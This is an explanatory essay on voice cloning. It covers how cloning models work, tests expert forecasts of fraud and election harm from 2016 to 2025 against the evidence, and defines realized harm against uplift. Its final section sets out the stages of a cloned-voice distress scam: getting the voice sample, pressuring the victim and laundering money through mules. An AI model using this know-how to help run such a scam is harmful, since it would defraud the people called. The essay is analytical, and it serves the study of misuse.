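# Voice cloning: predicted harm, recorded harm, and what the comparison says about forecasting AI misuse

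## What voice cloning is and how a harm forecast can be tested

Voice cloning uses a recording of a real person to produce synthetic speech that sounds like them. It can restore a familiar voice to people who have lost theirs through illness, but it can also let a criminal pose as a relative or a chief executive on the phone. Since about 2016, experts have warned that such impersonation would grow into a wave of fraud and that faked recordings of politicians would sway elections. Police complaints, victim surveys, insurance claims and election studies now cover enough years to compare with those warnings. The comparison depends on what the software does and on what a warning must specify before it can be tested against the records.

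### How software copies a voice

*Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Google, describes a voice cloning system made of three neural networks. A speaker encoder converts a few seconds of someone's speech into 256 numbers that represent how the person sounds, whatever the words. A synthesizer combines those numbers with a new text to produce a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the speech has at each frequency over time. A vocoder then turns the spectrogram into sound.

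Voice cloning needs so little audio because of the encoder. Jia and colleagues trained it on 36 million short recordings from 18,000 speakers to tell whether two recordings came from the same person. The encoder represents each recording as 256 numbers, and training made these numbers similar for recordings of the same speaker and very different for recordings of different speakers. The trained encoder needs only a few seconds of speech to place a new voice among thousands of others.

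The software can also work from a recording of someone speaking instead of a text, replacing the speaker's voice with the captured one (Xavier, 2025, *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust*). Engineers usually call this voice conversion.

### From hours of audio to seconds

In 2016 DeepMind introduced WaveNet, a network that generated raw sound one sample at a time. It sounded good but was slow. Synthetic voices of that period needed a lot of recorded speech. The usual training material was dozens of hours from a single speaker or hundreds of hours from many, according to *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Jia and colleagues reported that systems with many voices typically needed tens of minutes from each.

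Their own system needed about five seconds of audio. Human raters scored how closely the clones resembled the real speaker on a scale from 1 to 5. Clones made from one second of audio scored 2.85, from two seconds 3.17 and from five seconds 3.28, and ten seconds brought no further gain. So by 2018 the length of the sample was largely no longer the obstacle. But the clones were still well short of genuine recordings of the same speaker, which scored 4.67, and a speaker-recognition program could separate real voices from their clones with an error rate of under 3 percent. A few seconds of audio was therefore enough for a rough likeness in 2018 but not for a convincing one until about five years later, which matters when reading warnings from the years between.

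Voice cloning improved sharply with VALL-E, the Microsoft system that Wang and colleagues described in January 2023. VALL-E compresses sound into a sequence of discrete codes. Given the codes of a three-second sample and a new sentence to speak, it predicts which codes come next, much as a chatbot predicts text. Wang and colleagues trained it on 60,000 hours of English speech from more than 7,000 people. The codes capture the surroundings as well as the voice, so a clone can keep the anger or the room echo of the original sample. On one of two test collections, listeners rated the clones about as natural as real recordings.

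Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VALL-E 2*, then reported "human parity", meaning scores for robustness, naturalness and similarity at or above those of real speech. They limited the finding to two standard collections of recorded English and cautioned that the likeness depends on the length and quality of the sample and on background noise. They did not test whether the system could imitate a frightened voice on a bad phone line. Microsoft had no plans to put the system into a product or widen public access, so the research did not directly give criminals a tool they could use.

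People got access to voice cloning by other routes. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) lists commercial services such as ElevenLabs and open-source tools such as Tortoise-TTS, which people can run on their own machines. By November 2026, Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues had released the weights of a cloning model that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone (*ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, 2026). The amount of audio needed to clone a voice has barely changed. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) reports that modern systems require 3 to 10 seconds, and it uses a model that covers more than 600 languages.

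Extra samples still add little. The *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (October 2026) reports that using three clips instead of one raised a computed similarity score from 0.605 to 0.633, while a rival model reached 0.729 from a single clip. Most of the change since 2018 has therefore been in fidelity, languages and the number of people who can run the software. Anyone who bases a forecast on "the technology is improving" should specify which of these they mean.

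### What the term leaves out

Three other kinds of deception appear in the same statistics as voice cloning and can cause the same financial loss. A video deepfake shows a real person appearing to do or say something they never did, with or without a cloned voice. A human impersonator uses no software. For example, a caller sobs, claims to be a grandson and relies on the victim's panic to hide the difference in voice. A criminal may also have a language model write an email, or a call script that the criminal then reads in an ordinary voice.

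*The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) puts calls in which a scammer uses a cloned voice to pose as a family member in the same category as the 2024 case of the engineering firm Arup, where a finance employee transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was synthetic. The family calls make up more of the reported incidents, though the Arup case is better known. A bank could learn very little about either from a total for the category. Official counts have the same problem, since the FBI's figure for AI-related complaints covers any reported use of AI and does not show that anyone cloned a voice.

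The technical distinction between voice cloners and other generators is becoming less clear too. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) describes a video-and-sound generator that could clone voices after its developers added one small layer and trained it briefly. "Voice cloning harm" is itself a broad label. Sharma and colleagues sorted 569 recorded incidents, 1,067 reports from people in the United States and 2,221 Reddit discussions into 82 distinct risks, including fraud, loss of control over one's own voice and damage to a voice actor's livelihood.

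Attribution means deciding whether a criminal used AI, and voice cloning in particular, in a given case. It is hard because ordinary phone calls are seldom recorded, so the only evidence is often what the victim believes.

### What makes a warning testable

A warning can be tested only if it makes a specific claim. The most important details are who will cause the harm, who will suffer it, what kind of harm it is, how large it will be, when it will occur by, and what unit it will be counted in. For example, the invented warning "Voice cloning will soon fuel a wave of fraud" is too vague to test. A precise version, also invented, is "In 2025, Americans aged 60 and over will report to the FBI at least $100 million lost to callers who used a cloned voice to pose as a relative."

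| Particular | Vague sentence | Precise sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Not named | Callers posing as a relative |
| Victim | Not named | Americans aged 60 and over |
| Kind of harm | Fraud of any sort | Money lost to the caller |
| Size | "A wave" | At least $100 million |
| Date | "Soon" | Calendar year 2025 |
| Unit | None | Dollars in complaints to the FBI |

No record could refute the vague sentence. Believers and sceptics can disagree about whether a dozen newspaper stories make a wave, and "soon" sets no deadline. At best, a reader can identify the least demanding reading, which almost any year since 2019 would satisfy, and the most demanding one, which perhaps none would.

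The precise forecast can be graded by adding up the losses in complaints, but only if someone recorded which callers used a cloned voice. A total of $40 million would then show that the forecast was wrong and by how much. A general category for AI is not specific enough. The forecaster could instead predict losses to callers who pose as relatives, with or without a cloned voice, which complaint records can capture more readily. That forecast can be graded, but a rise in those losses might have nothing to do with AI. Much of the difficulty in grading voice-cloning forecasts comes from this trade-off between predicting harm specific to cloning and predicting something that can be checked against complaint records.

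### Realized harm, uplift and the baseline

Realized harm is harm that occurred, such as money that left an account. It excludes attempted calls, people's exposure to fakes and projected losses. Uplift is the part of realized harm that the same people could not have caused without the capability.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes several other uses of "uplift", from any gain in human performance to the help AI gives people planning an attack. It prefers the neutral term "treatment effect" because "uplift" presupposes that AI helps. But a voice clone with an odd rhythm might alert a victim whom a good actor would have fooled, making the uplift for that call negative. The paper also cautions against substituting a before-and-after comparison for a control group. Fraud that rises after cloning tools appear might have risen without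 them.

Some arithmetic makes the gap between the two measures concrete. Suppose that in one year criminals carry out 100 successful frauds with a cloned voice, and each takes $10,000. Realized harm is $1 million. Suppose also that 80 of the victims would have paid a human impostor just the same, and that only 20 of the frauds would have failed without the clone. The uplift is then

$1,000,000 − (80 × $10,000) = $200,000.

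A headline about 100 cloned-voice frauds would be accurate, but it would count five times as many victims as cloning added, because an actor would have fooled 80 of the 100 victims anyway. The uplift also depends on how much each victim loses. If the clone persuaded those 80 people to send $10,000 each where an actor would have got $8,000, the harm without cloning falls to $640,000 and the uplift rises to $360,000.

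*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) turns this reasoning into a framework for assessing what it calls marginal risk. The paper is about AI models whose weights anyone can download, but the steps also apply to a capability such as voice cloning. An analyst first identifies the threat and the people behind it, then establishes how much of the harm already exists without the new models and which defences already address it. The analyst then looks for evidence of risk beyond that baseline. Finally, the analyst assesses how easily new defences could counter the added risk and identifies the assumptions behind the whole estimate.

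In a distress scam, a fraudster phones someone, poses as a relative in an emergency and asks for money. Fraudsters can already do this with an ordinary telephone and some acting. Existing defences include the bank's checks on unusual transfers and the habit of hanging up and ringing the relative back. A cloned voice makes the call more believable, but it doesn't help the fraudster get the transfer past the bank's checks.

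Using the framework, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for faked sexual images of real people. They also graded seven published misuse analyses and found six incomplete. Their voice-cloning example, a 2019 paper by Ovadya and Whittlestone, was clear about the threat and its own assumptions but only partly addressed existing risk, existing defences, marginal risk and ease of defence. They stressed that incompleteness does not make an analysis wrong, but an incomplete analysis does not show on its own that the danger has grown.

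Estimates of marginal risk depend on the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first uses historical rates and past cases to estimate the risk without AI, then estimates how much AI adds. Many developers instead choose a moving baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that this can hide a steady rise in risk, because each increase looks small on its own. A 2026 cloning tool, for example, adds little to what was available in 2025 but a great deal to what was available in 2016. The fair baseline for a forecast made in 2016 or 2019 is the state of the world when it was written. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still make no systematic comparison with existing tools.

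### Four ways a count can mislead

Even a count of the right thing can mislead, and the most familiar reason is under-reporting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, finds that embarrassment and fear of further harm keep people and institutions from reporting AI-enabled fraud. If one victim in ten reports the fraud in the example above, the records show 10 frauds and $100,000 in losses, which is half the true uplift and a tenth of the realized harm. Changes in reporting or detection can also distort trends. The report's chapter on cyberattacks notes that a rise in observed attacks could come from better detection. Similarly, a publicity campaign about cloned voices could raise complaints even if the number of frauds stayed the same.

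Wrong attribution can make the count too high or too low, and the two errors won't necessarily cancel out. Someone fooled by a skilled human impostor may blame AI, particularly after reading about it. Someone who heard a good clone may never suspect it, and listeners in one study the report cites mistook clones for the real speaker 80 percent of the time.

When criminals switch from older methods to voice cloning, the count of cloned-voice frauds overstates the technology's effect, even if every case is correctly labelled. Suppose cloned-voice frauds go from 0 to 100, while all frauds by the same criminals go from 80 to 100. The first count suggests 100 extra frauds, but the total rose by only 20, or a quarter. To detect substitution, an analyst needs counts for every method, including older ones that no longer get coverage.

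The fourth distortion is harm that the warning itself prevented. If a forecaster predicts 130 frauds, and families who read the prediction agree on secret words that stop 30 of them, only 100 will be recorded. The forecast will look too high, although it was right about what would have happened without the warning. Any forecaster whose prediction was too high can claim this happened, so the claim should be believed only if there is separate evidence for it, such as surveys showing that many families adopted a secret word, or records showing that attempted calls kept rising while the share that succeeded fell.

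## What experts predicted between 2016 and 2025

The first public worry about voice cloning was more about evidence than fraud. In November 2016 Adobe demonstrated VoCo, research software that could imitate a person saying anything a user typed, given about 20 minutes of that person's speech. The Register questioned whether a recorded voice would still count as evidence (*What's that, Adobe?*, 2016). Eddy Borges Rey, a media lecturer at the University of Stirling, told the BBC that such editing made it hard for lawyers and journalists to rely on digital recordings. He also predicted that a commercial release of VoCo would face the same misuse and legal backlash as Photoshop, according to HuffPost UK's *Adobe's 'Photoshop For Voices'*.

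Borges Rey's prediction was conditional on Adobe selling VoCo, which the company called a research project. If VoCo never went on sale, the prediction could not be judged right or wrong. A testable version would be that once any similar tool is on the market, courts and newsrooms will more often face disputes about whether a recording is genuine. He did not say how much more often, or when.

In the spring of 2017, Lyrebird, a start-up in Montreal, cut the speech sample needed to clone a voice to one minute. Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, noticed a buzz, a faint robotic sheen and a lack of breathing sounds in its output. He told *Scientific American* ("New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice") that convincing real-time copying was still a few years away. His forecast was about software, so listening tests could settle it even if no crime took place. In the same article,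 the security technologist Bruce Schneier called the risk of encountering a fake clip "the new reality", a claim that is nearly impossible to refute.

Lyrebird also warned in its ethics statement that its technology could lead to fraud, stolen identities and the misleading of diplomats, Biometric Update reported. So by mid-2017 fraud had been predicted, but nobody had said who would lose money or how much.

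### The 2018 report on malicious use

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) tried to predict misuse more systematically in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The 26 authors came from universities, policy institutes, campaign groups and companies, and they built on a February 2017 workshop in Oxford. They argued that AI would make existing attacks cheaper and so more common, make some new attacks possible, and make attacks in general more effective, better targeted and harder to trace.

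"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) listed voice imitation among the new attacks, because most people cannot realistically mimic someone else's voice and software was learning to. It saw no obvious reason why synthetic speech could not become indistinguishable from real recordings, unless someone designed measures to authenticate speech. The argument works well for a faked recording of a politician, which thousands of people can replay and compare with the real voice, but it is weaker for a distress scam, which can succeed without a realistic imitation.

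Brundage and colleagues limited their report to technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, a period ending in February 2023. One co-author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, instead spoke of the next "five to ten years" in a University of Cambridge statement, which would extend the period to 2028. Brundage and colleagues also said that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts and that some might never happen. Their analysis assumed that adequate defences would not be developed in time.

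With those limits, the core claim is that by February 2023 attackers would be using synthetic speech to impersonate real people. A handful of well-documented cases would confirm it. The claim that such attacks would be more effective than older ones is much harder to confirm, because someone would have to compare success rates with and without the software.

If attacks are as hard to trace as predicted, much of the evidence for the other predictions will be missing. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack when they wrote, and noted that investigators may struggle to tell AI from human labour or simple automation. They also cited a survey of attendees at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62 percent expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. That prediction has a clear deadline, but it covers any use of AI in any attack.

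The 2018 report does not specify whether "indistinguishable" means that listeners take a clone for the real speaker or that they cannot tell the voice is AI-generated. A clone could pass one of these tests and fail the other. Barrington, Cooper and Farid measured both in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025). Listeners usually took a clone for the real speaker, and they correctly recognized a voice as AI-generated about 60 percent of the time.

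### Ransom calls and stolen elections

*Deep Fakes*, an article by the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron (2018), supplied the scenarios that later writers borrowed most. They posted a draft in July 2018, and the *California Law Review* published it the following year.

Chesney and Citron's (2019) most confident prediction was that deepfake technology would spread rapidly, whatever anyone did to prevent it. They considered this certain because deepfakes depend mainly on knowledge, which academics and companies have good reasons to publish, whereas the dangerous technologies that spread slowly depend on something scarce and physical, such as plutonium. They quoted the ethics statement of Lyrebird, which also expected others to build the technology anyway but argued that releasing it gradually would give society time to adapt.

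On fraud, they suggested that false kidnapping claims might extract ransoms more effectively if the caller could play audio of the supposed victim. This is an unusually clear forecast of uplift. An analyst would test it by comparing how often families pay when they hear a cloned voice with how often they pay when they hear an actor or no victim at all.

In the election scenario, an attacker releases a damaging fake early enough for it to spread but too late for the candidate to debunk it before the vote. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Deep Fakes and the New Disinformation War*, Chesney and Citron (2018) called this perhaps the most acute threat from deepfakes. They gave the hypothetical example of a fake video of Emmanuel Macron admitting to corruption, released 24 hours before the 2017 French election.

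To confirm that a forgery had tipped an election, researchers would need to show that it changed more votes than the winning margin, or kept that many voters at home. The forecast was only that this *could* happen, so a year without such a case does not refute it. The essay closes with the judgement that deepfakes "will not necessarily be disastrous", because detection, lawsuits and moderation by platforms would all improve, but later summaries often leave this out.

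Chesney and Citron also predicted a "liar's dividend", in which public figures find it easier to dismiss genuine recordings as people learn that recordings can be faked. This harm requires only public knowledge that cloning exists, so counting fakes would not measure it. The relevant evidence would be cases in which someone called a real recording fake and people believed them.

A year later, Charlet and Citron (2019) wrote in *Campaigns Must Prepare for Deepfakes* that it was "only a matter of time" before malicious content appeared about a major candidate in the 2020 US presidential race. The election gave their forecast a deadline, but the forecast was easy to fulfil because they included manipulated as well as fabricated content. A simple edit, such as slowing down a recording, would count.

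*Fighting Deepfakes When Detection Fails*, published by Brookings, took a more measured view. It accepted that a single well-timed fake might swing an election or temporarily crash the stock market, but did not consider this among the most likely outcomes. It predicted that large numbers of amateur fakes and influence campaigns would spread slowly and make the internet harder to trust. Testing this prediction would require measuring public trust repeatedly over years and separating the effect of deepfakes from other causes of distrust.

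Researchers continued to study the public-figure scenario for years. *The Deepfakes We Missed* classified 389 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025 by the threat they addressed, and 71 percent concerned video of public figures. Audio accounted for 28.5 percent, almost all of it tested on pre-recorded speech rather than live calls. The paper traces this emphasis partly to Chesney and Citron. That seems a little unfair, since their article discussed extortion, sexual exploitation and sabotage of private people before turning to elections. Researchers could also get face-swap videos of celebrities far more easily than recordings of scam calls.

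### Ranking AI crimes in London

In August 2020, University College London's *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020) reported that fake audio and video had come top of a list of worrying criminal uses of AI. The ranking came from a two-day workshop in February 2019 with 31 participants: 14 academics, 10 people from government, police and defence, and 7 from companies. Most worked in Britain. One company, iProov, sells identity checks based on faces, so it had a commercial interest in impersonation.

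Small mixed groups rated each crime on four dimensions: harm, criminal profit, how achievable it was, and how hard it would be to defeat. For each dimension they placed sticky notes on a grid of seven columns, with most of the spaces in the middle and a single space at each end. The organizers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the groups' results and put the four dimensions on a common scale. They then calculated a severity score for each crime:

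severity = min(achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + profit).

Severity is the smaller of the two sums, so a crime cannot rank high merely because it would be terrible if it were possible. For example, a crime might score 1.0 for achievability, 0.5 for difficulty of defeat, 1.5 for harm and 1.0 for profit. The first two scores add up to 1.5 and the last two to 2.5, so its severity is 1.5, and doubling the harm score would not change that.

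Audio and video impersonation scored highly on all four dimensions and ranked first among the 18 crimes in the final ratings (the university's announcement gave the number as 20). The participants imagined criminals video-calling elderly people while posing as their children, using phone conversations to gain access to secure systems, and faking footage of public figures. These are different crimes, and the ranking does not show which of them put the category first, or whether audio or video did.

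A forced ranking also doesn't show how serious each crime will be in absolute terms, since one must come first even if all 18 turn out to be trivial or all catastrophic. The testable claim is therefore that impersonation will be a more serious problem than any of the other 17 crimes over the 15 years the workshop considered, until about 2034. Checking this would require comparable figures for crimes as different as tailored phishing, burglary by small robots and the use of driverless cars as weapons.

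Impersonation scored lower for profit than for the other dimensions because the workshop's organizers thought criminals seeking money would find individuals easier targets than institutions. This claim is easier to check than the headline result. Researchers could test it with loss records that separate households from companies and show whether a voice was cloned.

### Regulators, police and the researchers' scripts

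Regulators had also taken up the subject by the time of the London announcement. On 28 January 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, held a workshop on voice cloning called *You Don't Say*. It covered medical benefits as well as the danger of impostors calling families and businesses. The workshop produced no estimate that anyone could later check, but the FTC was aware of the distress scam three years before it alerted the public.

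Academic papers described the crime in similar terms. *Hello, It's Me* (2021) set out two scripts: a "grandchild" stranded abroad asks for cash to get home, and a "boss" calls to confirm a money transfer requested in an earlier phishing email. Its survey gave some reason for caution about the grandchild script, because synthetic speech did not consistently fool people who rated recordings, and they spotted it more easily when they knew the speaker well. The paper also tested synthetic speech in live conversation, where listeners had no reason to be suspicious.

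*The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models* (2023) found that developers of speech software repeatedly mentioned fraud when they considered the harms of their own work. But the review found only 16 papers, across both music and speech, that discussed negative effects at all. *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, a review of the literature on foreseeable offences, described a different method of fraud, in which criminals would use AI first to gather personal data and then to forge an identity good enough to convince a bank. The criminals would deceive the bank, and the customer might not know until the money was gone.

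In 2020 Europol, the European Union's police agency, published *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* with a United Nations crime institute and the security software company Trend Micro. Europol's 2022 report on deepfakes, *Facing Reality?*, repeated an outside estimate that as much as 90 percent of online content might be synthetic by 2026. Few forecasts give both a number and a year, as this one does, but it measures synthetic content rather than harm, and most of that content could be harmless advertising or holiday pictures with AI-generated backgrounds. In its 2025 assessment of organized crime, Europol addressed harm more directly. It said that voice cloning makes fraud, extortion and identity theft worse, but did not estimate by how much.

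### The warnings of 2023 to 2025

After voice cloning improved and became easy to buy, officials began describing voice-cloning scams as already happening. In March 2023 the FTC told consumers that scammers were using cloned voices to make family-emergency calls more convincing, and that they needed only a short clip posted online. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued a similar notice in December 2024 and advised families to agree on a secret word.

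Unlike a forecast, an alert of this kind is accurate if the method is in use, even if only a few criminals have tried it. Neither agency estimated how many calls involved a clone, and readers could easily take the alerts as evidence of a wave of such calls. The agencies also told the public how to resist, so the alerts may have prevented some of the harm they described.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, published in January 2024, ranked misinformation and disinformation first among 34 global risks for the next two years. The Forum had surveyed 1,490 people from business, government, universities and civil society in September and October 2023, asking them to rate the likely severity of each risk from 1 to 7. They placed misinformation and disinformation fifth over ten years.

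The ranking is a summary of opinion. Respondents did not give a probability or a sum of money, and most probably had no special knowledge of synthetic speech. The category covered all false information, from state propaganda to rumour. *The Deepfakes We Missed* describes it as a ranking of AI-driven misinformation, which is narrower than what people were asked to rate, although the Forum emphasized AI in its commentary. Treated as a checkable claim, the ranking means that misinformation would do more damage between January 2024 and January 2026 than war, extreme weather, recession or any other listed risk, but there is no agreed unit for comparing them.

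Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told bankers at a Federal Reserve conference on 22 July 2025 that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity for moving large sums. He believed AI had already defeated that check, and he feared that a significant fraud crisis was coming very soon. Altman knew the technology well, since OpenAI had built a voice-cloning tool, Voice Engine, and limited its release. He had also co-founded a company that makes devices for proving that a user is human, so he stood to gain if banks looked for new ways to identify people.

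Altman's warning is about cloned voices fooling automated voice checks, whereas the FTC's was about them fooling relatives. Banks could end the first problem within a year by abandoning voiceprints, but distress scams would continue as before. Testing Altman's claim therefore requires the banks' own records of how many accounts criminals entered by passing a voice check and how much money they took, along with a threshold for what counts as a "crisis".

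At the end of 2025, Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist who develops tools for detecting deepfakes, thought voice cloning had already crossed an "indistinguishable threshold" (Lyu, 2025, *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*). He expected that in 2026 software would generate entire video-call participants in real time, and scammers would replace fixed videos with avatars that respond to the victim. His deadline is clear, but the headline is a stronger prediction than those in the article. If a few criminals used responsive avatars, that would confirm what Lyu expected of scammers, even if most readers had not been fooled by a deepfake.

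### What the sceptics expected

Some researchers thought the alarm about misinformation was misplaced and made their own forecasts. In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier challenged the common fears that generative AI would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality and tailor it to each reader.

They argued that more misinformation would matter little because false content was already plentiful and most people saw little of it. A small group consumed most of it, largely because they wanted to. Higher quality would also change little, since anyone who wanted a convincing fake could already make one with existing tools, and much successful misinformation was crude. They gave two reasons to doubt the effect of tailoring: the evidence that individually targeted messages persuade people much better than ordinary ones was weak, and the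 sender still has to reach the right person. Their argument can be tested as a prediction that the share of misinformation in what people read and hear, and its effect on their beliefs, will change little as generative AI spreads.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reached a similar conclusion in 2023, when they predicted that Meta's release of its language model LLaMA would not cause a surge in misinformation. Their reason, given in a follow-up essay, was that generative AI makes false content cheaper to produce but not to distribute. They restated both points in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

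Suppose, for example, that a propagandist spends $1,000 producing a fake recording and $99,000 getting voters to hear it. Software that makes production free would cut the cost of the campaign by only 1 percent. The prediction depends on distribution being the expensive part, and it would fail if people spread a striking fake on their own. Chesney and Citron expected them to, arguing that people pass on negative and surprising news. Whether fakes spread this way is probably the main disagreement between the two camps about elections.

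Both forecasts could still be right. The sceptics were predicting the total amount and effect of misinformation, while Chesney and Citron worried about a single recording released at the most damaging moment. One fake could decide a close election even in a year when the total did not rise.

Experts hardly disagreed about fraud. A fraudster who phones a grandmother has no distribution problem, because the audience is one person and the call costs almost nothing. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay explicitly set scams aside as a different problem, in which a more sophisticated fake might well be more convincing. The best-known sceptical forecasts were about politics, so they cannot be used as predictions that voice-cloning fraud would stay small.

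### Twelve claims to check

The table restates twelve of these forecasts as claims that evidence could in principle settle. Six have a deadline, counting those in which the forecaster only set a period for the analysis. One gives a size, the 90 percent figure that Europol repeated, but that figure does not measure harm. The London workshop and the World Economic Forum gave rankings. None of the twelve predicts a number of victims or an amount of money. The dollar figure often quoted with such warnings, $40 billion in US losses to AI-enabled fraud by 2027, is a projection by the consultancy Deloitte.

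| Who | When | What harm | What size | By when | Evidence that would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eddy Borges Rey | 2016 | Recordings become harder to use as evidence, if tools like VoCo go on sale | Not given | Not given | Disputes over authenticity in courts and newsrooms, before and after |
| Brundage and colleagues | 2018 | Attackers impersonate people with synthetic speech | Not given | February 2023 | Cases with technical proof of cloning |
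| Chesney and Citron | 2018 | A well-timed forgery tips an election | Not given | Not given | Votes changed by the fake, compared with the winning margin |
| Chesney and Citron | 2019 | Kidnapping hoaxes extract ransoms more effectively with fake audio or video | Not given | Not given | Payment rates with and without fakes |
| Charlet and Citron | 2019 | Malicious fake or altered content about a major US presidential candidate | Not given | 2020 election | One authenticated example |
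| University College London | 2020 | Audio and video impersonation is the most serious AI crime | First of 18 | About 2034 | Comparable harm figures for all 18 crimes |
| Europol | 2022 | Synthetic material dominates online content | Up to 90 percent | 2026 | A representative sample of online content |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | 2023 | No tidal wave of misinformation from openly released models | Not given | Not given | People's exposure to false content, before and after release |
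| Simon, Altay and Mercier | 2023 | Generative AI has little effect on misinformation | Little change | Not given | Audience data and studies of belief |
| World Economic Forum | 2024 | Misinformation is the most severe global risk | First of 34 | January 2026 | A common measure of damage for all 34 risks |
| Sam Altman | 2025 | A fraud crisis as AI defeats banks' voice checks | "Significant" | "Very soon" | Bank records of thefts that passed a voice check |
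| Lyu | 2025 | Scammers use avatars that respond in real time | Not given | End of 2026 | Recorded or forensically examined scam calls |

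## How a voice-cloning fraud works and which steps cloning makes easier

Most warnings about fraud were based on the assumption that a more convincing voice would bring in more money. Whether it does depends on how much criminals were limited by not having a convincing voice. A fraudster who phones a family also has to find the victim, keep them from checking the story, collect a payment and hide where it went, and cloning helps with only part of this work.

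### Distress scams before cloning

The FBI was receiving reports of distress scams by 2008, ten years before Google's researchers could produce even a rough likeness of a voice from five seconds of speech. German police call the same crime the *Enkeltrick*, or grandchild trick. Without cloning, the callers could not sound like a particular grandchild, so they planned the conversation to make the voice matter less.

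The caller typically gave no name and let the victim guess which grandchild was speaking. He cried, or claimed an injury or a bad line, to explain why he sounded odd. He soon handed over to a supposed lawyer or police officer, whose voice the victim had no reason to know. This second man demanded bail money that day. He also told the victim to keep the matter from the rest of the family, since one call to the real grandson would have ended the fraud.

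Victims don't have to be fully convinced. Tu, Doupé and colleagues ran mock phone scams without cloned voices for *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), and people often complied even while voicing suspicion.

Psychological pressure seems to matter a great deal in scams. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (Ma, Yanai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 102,054 reports filed with the Better Business Bureau's Scam Tracker between February 2024 and October 2025. Three-quarters of the reports described at least two psychological techniques, such as claiming authority or creating urgency. Among reports that gave a loss, each additional technique was associated with a 26 percent higher expected loss. The techniques may not cause the higher losses, because a longer scam gives the criminal time to use more techniques and to collect more payments.

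### From the voice sample to the money

A call to Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, one morning in May shows how the stages fit together. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, and played what sounded like the daughter sobbing and apologizing. He asked whether anyone was with her and ordered her not to speak. She followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. When she didn't find her daughter at the grocery store where he had said she would be, she phoned her and learned that she had been at work the whole time. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) presents this as voice cloning. The evidence is that Del Mastro recognized the voice, but a sobbing actress might have had the same effect.

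Cloning makes it harder to choose a victim. Before cloning, a criminal needed little more than a list of phone numbers and a guess about who had grandchildren. Now the criminal has to find someone whose voice is available and a second person who trusts them, has money and will answer the phone. Social media and stolen personal data help, but someone still has to search through them, and the clone is wasted if the match is wrong.

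Cloning adds a step to the fraud, because the caller must first get a sample of the voice. This is usually easy, since a few seconds from a public video may be enough, but it is harder if the relative never posts anything.

Cloning mainly makes it easier to produce the speech. Without it, an impostor needed nerve, some acting ability and a voice of roughly the right age and sex. With a commercial cloning service, which Barrington and colleagues found can cost as little as $5 a month, a man can produce the voice of somebody's daughter. But a prepared clip cannot answer questions. In the Del Mastro call, the supposed daughter spoke only briefly, and a man did the rest of the talking. Converting an impostor's speech live can get around this, but the impostor must again be able to act the part.

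Cloning has not changed the cost of placing the call, which was already almost nothing. Criminals could also already fake the number shown on the victim's phone. They are limited mainly by unanswered calls and the hours callers can work.

Applying pressure takes much more labour. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people become less guarded when a voice resembles one they know. A clone can therefore make the opening of the call more persuasive. But someone then had to spend five hours keeping Del Mastro from ringing her daughter, and he probably could not work on many other victims in that time.

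Cloning does not help with the last two stages, collecting the money and laundering it. The criminal needs a payment that the bank cannot easily reverse, and then accounts that hide where the money went. Money mules, who let criminals pass stolen funds through their accounts, take a share and may get caught. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (Erukude, Marella and Veluru, 2026) reports that in a 2019 fraud against a British energy company, the money reached Mexico through a shell company's account in Hungary. The criminals would have needed that account even if a person had imitated the voice on the call.

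A gang that already has money mules and phone numbers can use them for many kinds of scam. Ma and colleagues linked scam reports that shared a phone number, email address, web domain or IP address. The largest cluster contained 3,809 reports and covered all 18 types of scam in their classification. If a single group was behind it, that group could try cloned voices without setting up new ways to collect the money. But a shared address is weak evidence of a single group. In another cluster, two of the connecting IP addresses belonged to Shopify, which hosts many unrelated shops.

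### What listeners can hear

Researchers have tested whether a clone sounds like the same person as a real recording and whether it sounds human. A distress scam depends mainly on sounding like a specific person, while a caller posing as an unknown bank employee only needs to sound human.

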